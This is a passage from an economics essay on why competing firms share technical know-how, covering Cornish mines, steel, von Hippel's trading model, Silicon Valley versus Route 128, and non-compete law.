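Bessen and Nuvolari build their explanation on limits of this kind. They argue that a firm may lose no rent by sharing as long as an older, more expensive technology still supplies much of the market, whereas most accounts explain sharing by a benefit large enough to outweigh the lost rent.

Suppose rails sell for $100 a ton because most of them come from makers using an old process. Two mills with a new process make rails for $60 a ton, but they cannot expand quickly because few people know how to build and run a plant that uses it. One of them finds a way to cut its cost to $50. It earns $50 a ton whether or not it tells the other mill, because the two together make too few rails to affect the price. Now suppose that the new process has taken over the market and competition has brought the price down to $60. If the mill keeps its improvement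 to itself, it earns $10 a ton. If it shares the improvement, competition pushes the price down to $50 and neither mill earns anything.

If the argument is right, firms will share while the two technologies coexist and stop when the new one takes over. The history of American power looms fits this well. Mills and mechanics shared loom designs freely from about 1817, while the looms competed with handweavers and heavily taxed British imports. By 1833 power looms had replaced both for coarse cloth, and from that year the number of loom patents rose sharply.

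Steel fits the model less neatly. American Bessemer rails made up less than 1 per cent of the market in 1867 and 57 per cent in 1877, the year the sharing largely ended. But the highest profits that Bessen and Nuvolari report came later. The Pennsylvania Steel Company paid no dividend until 1873 and earned nearly 80 per cent of its capital in 1878, while the Edgar Thomson works earned 130 per cent in the boom year of 1881. The mills may still have been scarce enough to keep prices up. If so, the model implies that sharing would still have cost them nothing, so it does not explain why they stopped. The desire for market power, which Bessen and Nuvolari also mention, may be a better explanation.

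A Cornish mine could publish its results and still make money. Of the seven mines for which Bessen and Nuvolari give figures, Dolcoath reported on its engines the most, and it paid its investors about £20 for every £1 they put in. But among the other six, those that reported less tended to pay better, so the figures do not show that publishing made mines profitable.

Bessen and Nuvolari did not test their model on Cleveland. Old and new furnaces worked there side by side, the situation their model covers, but a test would need yearly figures for the older furnaces' costs and the price of iron.

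### Von Hippel's doubt about the ironmasters

Von Hippel suggested a simpler answer to Allen's puzzle, that the Cleveland firms were trading know-how. They may have told useful rivals about their best work in private, and kept it out of print or published it only once it had lost its value. Allen worked from the technical writings of the time, so he could not see what firms had left out. If von Hippel is right, the ironmasters behaved much like the minimill engineers, and there is no need to explain why they helped potential competitors for nothing.

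Publication dates could help decide between the two readings. If firms usually described a new furnace within months of starting it up, before rivals had built anything similar, they were publishing something of value. A delay of several years would favour von Hippel. Historians could also compare the published figures with the firms' own records, and check whether newcomers with nothing to offer in return built furnaces as tall and as hot as the established firms did. Schneider's account of ironmasters talking freely to strangers supports Allen. But he was speaking of strangers they had admitted to their works, and as a leading French ironmaster he might well have had something to offer in return.

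Von Hippel's reading is harder to apply to Cornwall, because the *Reporter* came out every month and published current results from working engines. Engineers could still have kept some tricks to themselves, but they were publishing the figures by which mine owners judged them. Von Hippel later credited Allen's paper with starting systematic thought about intentional open revealing, which he described as "much more radical" than the trading he had studied. By then he seems to have accepted that firms sometimes publish valuable knowledge on purpose.

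### How the sharing ended

In 1877 the American steel mills formed a new pool of the patents still in force, including ten of Holley's. They restricted these patents to firms already making Bessemer steel and stopped advertising for new members. Several newcomers entered the industry anyway, and the established firms later turned to mergers that eventually led to U.S. Steel. Engineers still exchanged some knowledge through their associations, which may be why Meyer continues the episode to 1885. In his general account, such networks disappear if the firms that grow out of them start keeping their research secret.

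No one in Cornwall closed the exchange in this way. Engine duty rose quickly until about 1846, after which further improvements became harder to find. Mines elsewhere then began to produce copper more cheaply, and Cornwall's share of world output fell from 53 per cent in the 1830s to 3 per cent in the 1870s. With fewer new engines to build, engineers had fewer chances to experiment, and average duty slowly declined while the *Reporter* continued to appear.

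## Models of when sharing with a rival pays

Bessen and Nuvolari explain why a firm may lose nothing by sharing while an older technology still sets the price. In an ordinary market, an engineer who helps a direct rival usually harms his own firm, which gains only if the rival's engineer later returns the favour. Von Hippel compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory.

### The prisoner's dilemma

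In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or to defect, meaning to take advantage of the other. In an example from *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, each player earns €3 if both cooperate and €1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, he gets nothing and the defector gets €5. Each player therefore earns more by defecting whatever the other does, €5 instead of €3 against a cooperator and €1 instead of nothing against a defector. Two players who care only about their own earnings will both defect and get €1 each, although they could have had €3 each by both cooperating.

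Game theorists also require that steady cooperation pay more than taking turns exploiting each other. It does here, since a player who alternates between €5 and nothing averages €2.50.

Cooperation can pay if the players meet repeatedly and do not know which meeting will be the last, because a player who defects today may face a defector tomorrow. Players who knew which round was the last would defect in it, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to enter strategies for the repeated game in a computer tournament. The winner, "tit for tat", cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

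### Two rivals with one secret each

Suppose two competing mills each have a piece of know-how that the other lacks. Let R be the rent a mill earns from a piece of know-how that its rival also has, and ΔR the extra rent it earns by keeping that know-how from the rival. In the waferboard example, R was $250,000 a year and ΔR was $50,000. ΔR will usually be small if other firms already have the know-how, because one more firm learning it makes little difference.

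Von Hippel assumes that both pieces of know-how have the same R and ΔR. If both mills stay silent, each earns R + ΔR from its own know-how. If both share, each has two pieces that its rival also has, and earns 2R. If only one shares, the silent mill earns R + ΔR from its own know-how and R from its rival's, for a total of 2R + ΔR, while the mill that shared earns R. The table gives one mill's earnings when R is 10 and ΔR is 4.

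| | Rival explains | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Mill explains | 2R = 20 | R = 10 |
| Mill stays silent | 2R + ΔR = 24 | R + ΔR = 14 |

Mutual trading beats mutual silence if 2R > R + ΔR, which simplifies to R > ΔR. The condition about taking turns gives the same result, because a mill that alternately exploits its rival and lets the rival exploit it earns 3R + ΔR over two rounds, compared with 4R from steady trading.

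Now suppose ΔR is 12 and R is still 10. Each mill earns 22 if both keep their secrets and 20 if both trade. The mills no longer face a dilemma, because an agreement to trade would leave both worse off.

Even when R exceeds ΔR, a mill that expects only one exchange earns more by staying silent. If R is 10 and ΔR is 4, it earns 4 more whether or not the rival talks. Trading therefore pays only if the two mills expect to deal with each other again.

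### How likely the next exchange must be

Von Hippel concluded that trading usually pays best in the long run if R exceeds ΔR, but he did not calculate how likely further exchanges must be for this to hold. The calculation below extends his model by putting his four payoffs into the usual formula for repeated games, which *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* sets out.

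Let w be the weight a mill gives to the next exchange relative to the present one. This weight is the chance that the next exchange will happen, reduced somewhat because a saving next year is worth less than a saving today. Suppose also that a mill never again trusts a rival that has cheated it.

A mill that always shares earns 2R in every round. Since each round counts w times as much as the one before, its total is 2R/(1 − w). A mill that cheats earns 2R + ΔR once and R + ΔR in every later round, for a total of 2R + ΔR + w(R + ΔR)/(1 − w). Sharing is at least as good as cheating if

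w ≥ ΔR/R.

With R at 10 and ΔR at 4, w must be at least 0.4 for cheating not to pay. The cheat gains 4 once and then loses 6 in every later round, because it earns 14 instead of 20. If w is 0.5, all later rounds together count as much as one present round, so the cheat gives up 6 to gain 4. If w is 0.3, they count for only 0.43 of a round, so the cheat gives up about 2.6 for the same gain.

If the mills are almost certain to go on dealing with each other, w is close to 1 and the condition becomes von Hippel's, that R must exceed ΔR. His result is therefore the case most favourable to trading. Suppose instead that two engineers need each other's help only every five years, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance that they lose touch. The chance that they are still in contact when help is next needed is about 0.59, which is enough to support trading when ΔR is 4, but not when it is 7.

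Engineers on the telephone usually take turns helping, whereas in the model both mills decide at the same time. The condition for sharing to pay is the same in either case. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes a simple game in which helping has a cost to the giver and a benefit to the receiver. Von Hippel's payoffs have this structure, with ΔR as the cost and R as the benefit. An engineer who helps today gives up ΔR in return for R at the next call, discounted by w.

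The punishment need not be permanent either. If the two mills respond to cheating by sharing nothing for one round and then resume trading, w must be at least ΔR/(R − ΔR), or about 0.67 in the example. Tit for tat works at the original 0.4, because the mill that cheated has to help once without getting anything back before its rival will share again.

### Aerospace engineers before a contract

Von Hippel thought ΔR was small for most know-how, because a competent firm could work out the answer itself and manage without it in the meantime. He gives the example of an aerospace engineer struggling to make a part precisely from a new composite material. The engineer's firm could make the part but had to scrap many of them. A colleague at a rival firm had solved the problem by experimenting with the mould design and processing temperatures, and explained what he had found. Von Hippel compares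 refusing such help to refusing to share spare parts with a rival that uses the same machine. If every firm refused, they would all keep larger stocks and lose more production time, and none would gain much on the others.

Some aerospace engineers told von Hippel that they traded know-how freely, except before an important government contract, when they held back anything that might affect who won. After the government awarded the contract, they went back to sharing the same know-how.

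Von Hippel argues that a rival normally has time to solve the problem itself but may not before a bid, so a refusal could decide who wins. In the example above, ΔR would rise from 4 to 12 for a few months while R stayed at 10. Each firm would then earn 22 by keeping quiet and 20 by trading, so neither would have reason to treat the other's silence as cheating. That may be why they could resume trading so easily.

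This evidence comes from a few interviews, and von Hippel inferred the rise in ΔR from the behaviour he was trying to explain. An order from managers to say nothing during a bid could have produced the same pattern. A better test would be to record whether engineers kept helping with problems that had no bearing on the contract, as they should have if von Hippel is right.

Some know-how keeps a high ΔR for years because it came from unusual insight or expensive research that rivals cannot easily repeat. The minimill's $140 rolling method probably had a high ΔR too, because the premium depended on exclusivity. ΔR is close to zero between firms that do not compete. Von Hippel found that electricity and gas utilities, which serve separate regions, shared know-how extensively. ΔR can be negative if, for example, helping competitors adopt a common compact disc standard enlarges the market for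 a firm's own discs.

A rival might also offer to pay for know-how. Von Hippel reports that oil and chemical companies sometimes sell or license it formally, because it is typically too valuable to exchange by telephone. But a licence cannot make sharing worthwhile if ΔR exceeds R. If R is 10 and ΔR is 12, the buyer gains 10 and the seller loses 12, so no price would be acceptable to both. A licence is useful when R exceeds ΔR and both are large enough to justify the cost of negotiating.

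### Conversations in which one idea leads to another

The engineers in von Hippel's examples give each other finished solutions, but in research, one person's unfinished idea may allow somebody else to think of the next. In 2008 the economist Jeremy Stein published a model of such conversations between competitors.

Suppose Ann and Ben run competing firms, and Ann has an idea that would cut the cost of production. If she tells Ben, he will think of an improvement on it with probability p. He can then tell her, she may improve on his idea, and the conversation continues until one of them has nothing to add. Neither can think of the next idea without an honest account of the last one. Each idea saves a fraction β of what the one before it saved. A fraction θ of each firm's customers could buy from either firm, and the rest can buy only from that firm.

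Say that Ann's latest idea saves her $1 per customer. If she keeps it to herself, she has a cost advantage over Ben among the customers they compete for, which is worth θ dollars when averaged over all her customers. If she tells him, she loses this advantage but can expect more ideas. The next one is worth β dollars and comes with probability p, the one after that is worth β² and comes with probability p², and so on. Together they are worth pβ/(1 − pβ). Ben will know these ideas too, so Ann profits from them only among the customers she has to herself, who make up 1 − θ of the total. She should therefore speak if

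(1 − θ) × pβ/(1 − pβ) ≥ θ,

which simplifies to pβ ≥ θ.

In Stein's numerical example p is 0.5, β is 0.95 and the firms compete for a tenth of their customers. Since pβ is 0.475, Ann and Ben should talk honestly, as they would with any overlap up to 47.5 per cent of their customers. If they competed for half, Ann would keep her idea to herself and the conversation would never start. The condition stays the same as the conversation goes on, because later ideas are worth less and hiding them brings less advantage.

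In Stein's model, Ann is honest because a false account would leave Ben unable to think of anything useful to her. She does not fear retaliation, as she would in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because Ben would discover that her idea was false only after the conversation was over, when it was too late to punish her. Stein proves that competitors in this situation would never tell each other the truth if each could think of new ideas without the other's help. The model seems to describe research better than it describes advice about a jammed machine, which the caller can test within days.

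When the conversation ends, Ben must decide whether to talk to Carla, another competitor. In replying to Ann, he gave away one idea at a time in the hope of getting one back. Carla has heard nothing yet, so he would have to tell her everything he and Ann had worked out for the chance of one new idea. With the same figures, Ben should talk to Carla only if he and Ann produced six ideas or fewer.

Good ideas therefore tend to stay within a small circle, while less developed ones travel further. If everyone is more talented, so that p is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the first conversation produces an average of five ideas instead of two, but the expected number of later conversations falls from 6 to 4.25. Stein did not test this on engineers, and doing so would be hard because if Ben kept quiet, he might be following a norm like the minimills' rule against passing on another firm's know-how.

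Ganglmair and Tarantino (2014), in *Conversation with secrets*, study a conversation in which one person may hold a secret that would turn the payoffs in his favour. He will reveal it if that stops the other person, who has no such secret, from ending the conversation early. Ganglmair and Tarantino too find that competition makes a conversation harder to sustain.

### More than two firms

*Spatial Proximity and Complementarities in the Trading of Tacit Knowledge* (Aydogan and Lyon, 2004) models several rival firms that meet to exchange what they know. A firm's costs fall when a rival explains something to it, and fall further when both explain, because they combine their knowledge. Suppose there are five firms, and each explanation cuts the listener's unit cost by $4. Once the firms have met, honest sharing by all is stable even in a single meeting if combining knowledge saves each firm more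 than another $1 per partner. With only two firms, it would have to save more than $4. The threshold is lower with five because a firm that holds back loses the combined benefit with every partner, while each rival loses only what that one firm would have contributed. Silence by everyone is also stable, because a firm gains nothing by being the only one to talk.

If combining knowledge saves less than this, the firms will share only if they meet repeatedly and punish cheats. Eaton and Eswaran (1997), in *Technology-Trading Coalitions in Supergames*, found that expelling a cheat while the others continue to trade sustains cooperation better than breaking up the group. One likely reason is that the expelled firm must then compete with rivals who are still learning from one another.

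Aydogan and Lyon also found that where firms meet can matter. Meeting in one central place saves on travel, but a firm can listen to all its rivals there and tell them nothing. If firms visit one another in pairs, the rivals will notice a cheat after it has deceived only some of them. Suppose, using the earlier figures and treating each relationship as a separate game, that an engineer has three partners who will all stop helping him once he cheats one of them. Cheating one partner gains him 4 but then loses him 18 a round, so he will stay honest if w is at least 0.18. If he can cheat all three at one meeting, he gains 12, and w must again be at least 0.4.

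Trading in pairs also slows the spread of know-how. In *Knowhow trading as economic exchange*, Carter (1989) describes know-how trading as barter between long-term partners who choose each other and exchange what one of them already knows. She argues that pairwise exchange limits the firm's loss of competitive advantage but does not eliminate it. The loss depends partly on whether partners pass on what they hear, which von Hippel's four payoffs leave out. Suppose a method's owner loses 4 for each competitor that learns it. If the partner passes it to two others, the owner's loss rises from 4 to 12, more than the 10 it can expect in return.

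An engineer who expects others to pass on a piece of know-how also has reason to trade it while it is still new because, as von Hippel points out, it is worth nothing to someone who has already heard it. He also suggests that firms might form clubs, so that American semiconductor makers, for example, might trade with one another but not with Japanese firms.

Pyka (1996), in *Informal Networking*, objects that models like von Hippel's require firms to know all the payoffs in advance, which is unrealistic in research. In his own model, firms follow habits and respond to what others do. The more firms share, the more likely a secretive firm is to start sharing and the less likely a sharing firm is to stop. The strength of this effect depends on how important technology is in the industry.

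When technology matters little, about half the firms end up sharing, but once its importance passes a threshold, the industry tends towards one of two states. At one and a half times the threshold, Pyka's equation gives either about 93 per cent of firms sharing or about 7 per cent, depending on small chance events early on. This might explain how the minimills came to trade while, according to Quanex, makers of speciality steel with similar processes kept their secrets. But Pyka assumes that firms tend to do what others are doing, and his model has no equivalent of ΔR, so it shows how an industry could settle into sharing or secrecy but not which is more profitable.

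### Partners with unequal knowledge

Von Hippel's assumption that both pieces of know-how are worth the same is easy to relax. Each firm should compare what it expects to receive with what it will lose by sharing. If a mill loses 4 by explaining its method and expects something worth 3 in return, it should refuse, however much the method would help the caller. Unequal value can also make trading easier. Explaining a repair may save the caller 50 and cost the helper only 1, and the helper may need similar help next year.

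The model therefore implies that engineers will prefer partners who know a lot, which agrees with Schrader's survey of requests granted and refused. Von Hippel cites a study by Collins that found a similar preference among scientists who did not sell anything. Nearly all of these scientists, who worked on a type of laser in university and government laboratories, said they preferred to give information only to those who had something to give back. Schrader concludes that trading cannot replace a firm's own research, because a firm that stops learning soon has nothing to offer.

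### When the engineer gains personally

In all these models except Pyka's, a firm or player decides by comparing its gains and losses. In practice an engineer decides whether to share, and he may gain from sharing when his employer loses. Suppose R is $10,000 and ΔR is $12,000, so the firm loses $2,000 on the exchange even if the rival returns the favour. If the engineer's bonus gives him 1 per cent of the firm's profit, he loses $20, and the rival's gratitude could easily be worth more to him than that. If R is $1 million and ΔR is $3 million, the firm loses $2 million and his share is $20,000, but a better job at the rival firm might still outweigh it.

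The conflict can also make an engineer too cautious. If R is $10,000 and ΔR is $4,000, the firm gains $6,000 from a trade, but the engineer's share is only $60. He will probably say nothing if he thinks he could lose his job for talking to a competitor. He may also be cautious because, according to psychological research that Schrader cites, people who are uncertain about an outcome tend to give more weight to losses than to gains. If he counts every loss double, w must reach 0.8 instead of 0.4 before he will trade with the same R and ΔR.

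Job moves widen the gap between an engineer's interest in sharing and his employer's. An engineer who changes employers takes his contacts with him, so a favour he earned by sharing his old firm's know-how may be returned after he has left. He might therefore put the chance of a return at 0.7 when the chance that his present employer will benefit is only 0.3. If ΔR is 4 and R is 10, sharing is in his interest but not his employer's.

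A firm cannot easily correct this by watching its engineers. Carter notes that know-how trading is "off the books" and so hard to evaluate and manage. Severinov (2001), in *On Information Sharing and Incentives in R&D*, assumes that firms typically cannot observe or directly restrict what their employees tell each other, and asks how they might influence it through pay. For example, an engineer who earns a bonus for finishing a project has a reason to trade for anything that speeds it up, even if the trade hurts the rest of the firm. If his pay depends on the whole firm's profit, he has some reason to consider ΔR.

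Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, analyse the tension between firms and scientists who have a "taste for science" and want to disclose their work openly. Such scientists value publication even if no rival ever shares anything with the firm in return, so an employer that wants to hire them may have to let them publish some things it would rather keep secret.

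A firm could write detailed rules about what its engineers may share, but Schrader found no steel company that had done so, and he thought such rules would be inflexible and might demotivate people. He preferred to give engineers a stake in the firm's success and enough information to judge what a secret was worth. He cited a West German study in which technical middle managers felt poorly informed about their firms' goals and strategies. Even a loyal engineer who is poorly informed may misjudge ΔR, as the production people who explained the $140 rolling method perhaps did.

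## Silicon Valley and Route 128

Engineers who often change employers have more reason to trade know-how than the firms they work for, because they take the goodwill they have earned with them. In Silicon Valley, the electronics district south of San Francisco, they changed employers very often. Staff turnover at the region's electronics firms averaged more than 35 per cent a year in the 1970s. AnnaLee Saxenian, in *Regional Advantage* (1994), treated this movement as one reason why the Valley pulled ahead of its main American rival, the electronics cluster along Route 128, a highway around Boston. (A cluster is a concentration of firms in one industry within one region.)

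### Two electronics regions

Both clusters grew up around universities. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up Lincoln Laboratory with Air Force money in 1951. Scientists from the laboratory founded more than fifty companies, including the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), according to *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* by the law professor Ronald Gilson (1999). In California, Frederick Terman, Stanford's dean of engineering, copied what he had seen in Boston during the Second World War. He enlarged the engineering school, and Stanford opened graduate courses to engineers from local companies and turned some of its land into an industrial park.

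In 1965 Route 128 had about three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley. By 1975 the two had roughly the same number, and by 1990 Silicon Valley had far more. The figures below come from Saxenian's book, as Gilson reports it, and from her article *Inside-Out* (1996).

| | Silicon Valley | Route 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor and component jobs, 1959 | 10,000 | 27,500 |
| Semiconductor and component jobs, 1970 | 28,500 | 19,500 |
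| Semiconductor and component jobs, 1980 | 64,000 | 19,000 |
| New technology jobs, 1975–1990 | about 150,000 | about 50,000 |
| Electronics exports, 1990 | over $11 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Firms among the 100 fastest-growing in US electronics, 1990 | 39 | 4 |

Both regions had a crisis in the 1980s. Foreign competition hurt Silicon Valley's chip makers, and smaller computers began to replace the minicomputers that Route 128 made. Silicon Valley recovered quickly, largely through new companies. By the end of the decade, its public companies founded in the 1980s had combined sales of more than $22 billion, compared with $2 billion for those on Route 128.

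Saxenian starts her comparison of job growth in 1975, when the regions were about the same size but already growing at very different rates. Over the previous ten years, technology employment had risen about fivefold in Silicon Valley and had not quite doubled along Route 128. Whatever caused the gap of the 1980s was probably at work well before then.

### Open networks and self-contained firms

In Saxenian's account, Silicon Valley firms specialised, bought what they needed from their neighbours, and competed hard while their engineers exchanged news of markets and technology. The big Route 128 firms designed and made nearly everything themselves, kept their work secret and expected loyalty from employees. DEC treated people who left as outcasts, so its engineers lost contacts they could have had at other firms through former colleagues.

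Saxenian drew on more than a hundred interviews, along with company histories and regional statistics. Silicon Valley engineers described meeting after work at bars such as Walker's Wagon Wheel in Mountain View, where they talked about competitors, customers, new technology and problems with their chips. They also phoned acquaintances at rival firms for help. One executive said he would call the head of another company about a technical problem, even if they had never met, and expect an answer. Hobbyists at the Homebrew Computer Club showed one another the machines they were building, and members went on to found more than twenty companies, including Apple.

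These stories resemble what the minimill engineers told von Hippel. But Saxenian did not count requests granted and refused, as Schrader did, so her interviews cannot show how often the talk solved anyone's problem or what the helper got back. People in a successful region may also remember its sociable side better than its secrets. (Researchers have since used phone records to measure how often workers at different Valley firms meet.)

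Saxenian's best-documented case of knowledge reaching a rival is DEC's research laboratory in Palo Alto. In the early 1980s its engineers developed advanced processors and software for workstations, which were powerful desktop computers for engineers. Headquarters in Massachusetts largely ignored the work because DEC's existing minicomputers were making good money. Insiders said the laboratory did more for Silicon Valley firms such as Sun Microsystems than for DEC, because its findings spread quickly through technical papers and local industry meetings. This was leakage for DEC, and Sun became one of its main competitors, but in a comparison of regions the same events count as a success for Silicon Valley.

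DEC also allows a comparison within a single company. Tom Furlong managed its workstation projects in Massachusetts and then in Palo Alto, and he said that bringing a new workstation to market took twice as long in the East and needed many more people. He attributed the difference to the outside suppliers he could use in California, whereas in Massachusetts he had to rely on DEC's own departments. He was still running DEC's workstation group in Palo Alto when he said this, which may have influenced his view.

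Suppliers are also central to Saxenian's comparison of Sun with Apollo Computer, a Route 128 firm. Apollo introduced the first engineering workstation in 1980, two years before Sun was founded, and by most accounts had the better product. It designed its own processor and operating system. Sun bought nearly all its components and used the widely available UNIX operating system, which let it release four generations of major products in five years and sell at half Apollo's price. Sun overtook Apollo in 1987. Two years later Sun had sales of over $3 billion, and Hewlett-Packard bought Apollo, which had fallen to fourth place.

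Sun's rise is good evidence for the value of specialised suppliers and open technical standards, but weak evidence on whether Sun's engineers learned anything from engineers at competing firms. Suppliers can carry know-how between rivals, as they did in steel, but Saxenian does not trace any particular technique from one workstation maker to another.

She does rule out several simpler explanations. Land, offices and labor cost more in Silicon Valley, and tax rates in the two states differed little. Route 128 depended more on military contracts, but its downturn began in 1984, while the value of those contracts was still rising.

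The charge of hindsight is harder to answer. A reviewer from the Boston area, in the magazine column *Programmer's Bookshelf*, found Saxenian's book disappointing because its argument could have explained the opposite outcome just as well. Had Route 128 won, the reviewer argued, its success would have been credited to firms that did everything themselves, and the Valley's small companies would have looked too narrow to see where technology was heading. To meet this objection, Saxenian would need to study regions she had not chosen for their outcomes.

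### The industries each region started with

Kenney and von Burg (1999), in *Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence*, argue that the regions diverged because Silicon Valley specialised in semiconductors and Route 128 in minicomputers. Chips can go into almost any electronic product, so each improvement in them created openings for new companies, whereas minicomputers led to few other products. In their account, the decisive event was that William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, happened to set up his company near Palo Alto. Some of his engineers left to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and former Fairchild employees went on to found Intel and scores of other firms.

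Kenney has also questioned whether Saxenian has cause and effect the right way round. *The Coevolution of Technologies and Institutions* argues that culture is "as much a dependent variable as it is an independent variable". People in a region full of new companies learn that leaving a job is safe and that a former colleague may be a future customer, so their openness might be partly a result of the region's growth.

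In her *Comment* (1999) on Kenney and von Burg's paper, Saxenian pointed out that Route 128 also had advanced chip makers and asked why so few new firms there used that skill. Her better example is computer networking. By her account, Route 128 had many early networking firms, some of them market leaders, yet by the mid-1990s three Silicon Valley companies (Cisco, 3Com and Ascend) dominated the industry. She blames the secrecy and self-sufficiency of firms such as Cabletron. But she also mentions Chipcom, a Route 128 firm that deliberately built an open organisation and still missed the same change in technology, so openness within one firm was evidently not enough.

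The employment figures partly undercut both sides. Silicon Valley already had a large lead in chips by 1970, long before the workstation makers that Saxenian compares, which supports Kenney and von Burg. But in 1959 Route 128 had nearly three times as many semiconductor jobs as Silicon Valley, which suggests that an early start in chips was not enough.

### Agreements not to work for a competitor

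Gilson accepts that job changes spread knowledge through Silicon Valley but thinks that law, more than culture, made them so common. Many American employers ask staff to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to join a competitor or start a competing business for some time after leaving. Massachusetts courts enforced these agreements, but California has refused to since the 1870s, when it drew up its legal codes. Its legislators cannot have had the electronics industry in mind.

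His argument is based on a problem like the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a firm loses 4 when an engineer leaves for a rival and gains 10 when it hires one from a rival. If every firm loses one engineer and hires one, each gains 6. A firm that keeps its own engineers with non-compete agreements while still hiring from rivals gains 10, so every firm has a reason to use the agreements. If they all do, nobody moves and each gains nothing. A law that makes the agreements unenforceable removes that incentive for all firms at once.

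Silicon Valley employers acted as if they felt this temptation. Early on, they took legal action against employees who left, and accepted the constant movement only after those efforts failed. In 1997 the software company Informix sued eleven programmers the day after they left for its competitor Oracle.

Gilson calls the two regions a natural experiment, but they differed in much more than their law, including their industries, universities and the age of their leading firms. The same law applied throughout California, but not every part of the state developed as Silicon Valley did. Gilson warns that other states may not get the same result by copying California's rule, because an industry that depends on costly original research could lose more from weaker protection than it gains from shared knowledge.

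### Measuring who changed jobs

Saxenian and Gilson both assume that Silicon Valley's engineers changed jobs more often than engineers elsewhere. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut checked this for semiconductors by using patents, which name both the inventor and the company that owns the invention. An inventor whose next patent belongs to a different company has probably changed employers. Gilson reports from their 1998 manuscript that patent-holding semiconductor engineers in Silicon Valley moved between firms in the region eight times as often as their counterparts around Route 128. (They also used patent citations to connect these moves with the local spread of knowledge.)

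Some of that difference must come from job opportunities, since engineers can only change jobs within a region if other employers there need them. By 1980 Silicon Valley had more than three times as many semiconductor jobs as Route 128. The method also leaves out most engineers, because they never patent.

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, used a broader source, the monthly household survey from which the US government calculates unemployment. Since 1994 it has asked people whether they still work for the same employer as a month earlier. Among college-educated men in the computer industry in the country's main computer clusters, just under 2 per cent changed employer in an average month. Being in Silicon Valley added about 0.8 of a percentage point, or roughly 40 per cent. If the moves were spread evenly, that is the difference between about 21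 and 28 per cent of the men changing employer in a year.

Computer workers elsewhere in California changed jobs about as often as those in Silicon Valley. This supports Gilson, because the state's ban on non-compete agreements applies in both places. But Californians outside the computer industry changed jobs no more often than people in other states, although the ban covers them too. The ban seems to matter mainly where workers already have reasons to move.

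California's law has hardly changed since the 1870s, so these comparisons cannot separate its effect from the effects of other things that make California different. Michigan offers a better test. According to FindLaw's *Non-Compete Agreements Take a Toll on Specialized Technical Workers, MIT Researcher Finds*, the state had banned non-compete agreements for nearly 75 years when legislators overhauling antitrust law repealed the ban by mistake in 1985. Because the repeal was unintended, it probably wasn't a response to what engineers were doing at the time.

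Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patents to follow inventors before and after Michigan repealed its ban on enforcing non-compete agreements. They compared Michigan with states that still refused to enforce the agreements, and controlled for swings in the car industry. Michigan inventors became about 8 per cent less likely to change jobs relative to inventors in the other states. The effect was larger for inventors with firm-specific skills and for specialists in narrow technical fields, who presumably had few places to go except a competitor.

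This is the best evidence that the law affects movement, and it suggests that the law accounts for only part of Silicon Valley's difference. Movement fell by 8 per cent in Michigan, whereas Silicon Valley's rate is 40 per cent above average. The long-run effect could be larger, because Michigan's employers and engineers had grown used to the old rule. Patent data would also have missed the move of any inventor who stopped patenting afterwards.

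All three studies measure how often people moved, but none shows that the moves made a region grow. Fallick and colleagues also offer a reason for job-hopping that doesn't require spillovers. Computer firms often develop competing designs for the same component, and when one design succeeds, engineers can leave the other firms and help the successful one expand. The region benefits from having its best people work on its best designs, even if they bring no know-how from their old employers.

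### A new hire and a telephone call

Engineers who take know-how to a new employer bring more than they could explain over the telephone. The waferboard engineer who phoned a competitor could learn how to regulate the moisture in his wood. If the competitor's engineer came to work for him, he would also have someone who could see when the wood was about to cause trouble, knew which experiments had failed, and could spend months adapting the method to a different machine. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and Gilson says firms transfer tacit knowledge most effectively by hiring the people who have it.

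The first firm also loses more when an engineer leaves than when he answers a call. An engineer who answers a call chooses what to explain and keeps working for his employer, and the caller owes him a favour. When he leaves, the firm loses his work, and it may also lose ΔR, the extra rent that comes from keeping a rival ignorant, on everything he knows that the new employer can use. The new employer owes the firm nothing. The firm gets something back only by hiring from others, so its return depends on the region as a whole. Robert Noyce, one of Intel's founders, described the result when he wrote of "the mobility of our personnel, which quickly diffuses knowledge of new techniques".

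Firms can limit what departing engineers use at a new employer without preventing the move, as Agarwal and colleagues found with semiconductor companies that had a record of suing over patents. A non-compete agreement prevents an engineer from joining a rival but not from phoning a friend who works there, although the engineer must still keep trade secrets.

The law Gilson describes can explain the conversations at the Wagon Wheel only indirectly, through its effect on job moves. An engineer who may soon want a job at a nearby firm has a reason to be known as helpful, and after three jobs he has former colleagues at three firms to ask for advice. More job moves should lead to more talk, which makes the two hard to separate. Neither Saxenian's interviews nor the studies of mobility can show how much of the Valley's shared knowledge spread through each.

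### The law since 2024

California's rule is now Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, which voids any contract that restrains a person "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for agreements that restrict an employee only slightly.

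Two further statutes took effect on 1 January 2024. Senate Bill 699 makes these agreements unenforceable in California wherever and whenever the employee signed them, and it lets employees sue an employer who tries to impose or enforce one. Assembly Bill 1076 wrote the *Edwards* decision into the code and made it unlawful to put a void non-compete clause in an employment contract. It also gave employers until 14 February 2024 to tell affected staff, including those who had left since the start of 2022, that their clauses were void. Assembly Bill 692 covers contracts signed from 1 January 2026 and generally stops employers from charging workers for leaving, for instance by making them repay training costs. It allows some agreements to repay a signing bonus.

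California law now protects an engineer who signed a non-compete agreement in Boston and takes a job in San Francisco, but a Massachusetts court might still apply Massachusetts law. That law has moved somewhat closer to California's. Since October 2018 it has generally limited non-compete agreements to one year and required employers to pay part of the engineer's salary during that time or offer some other agreed compensation. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in 2025.

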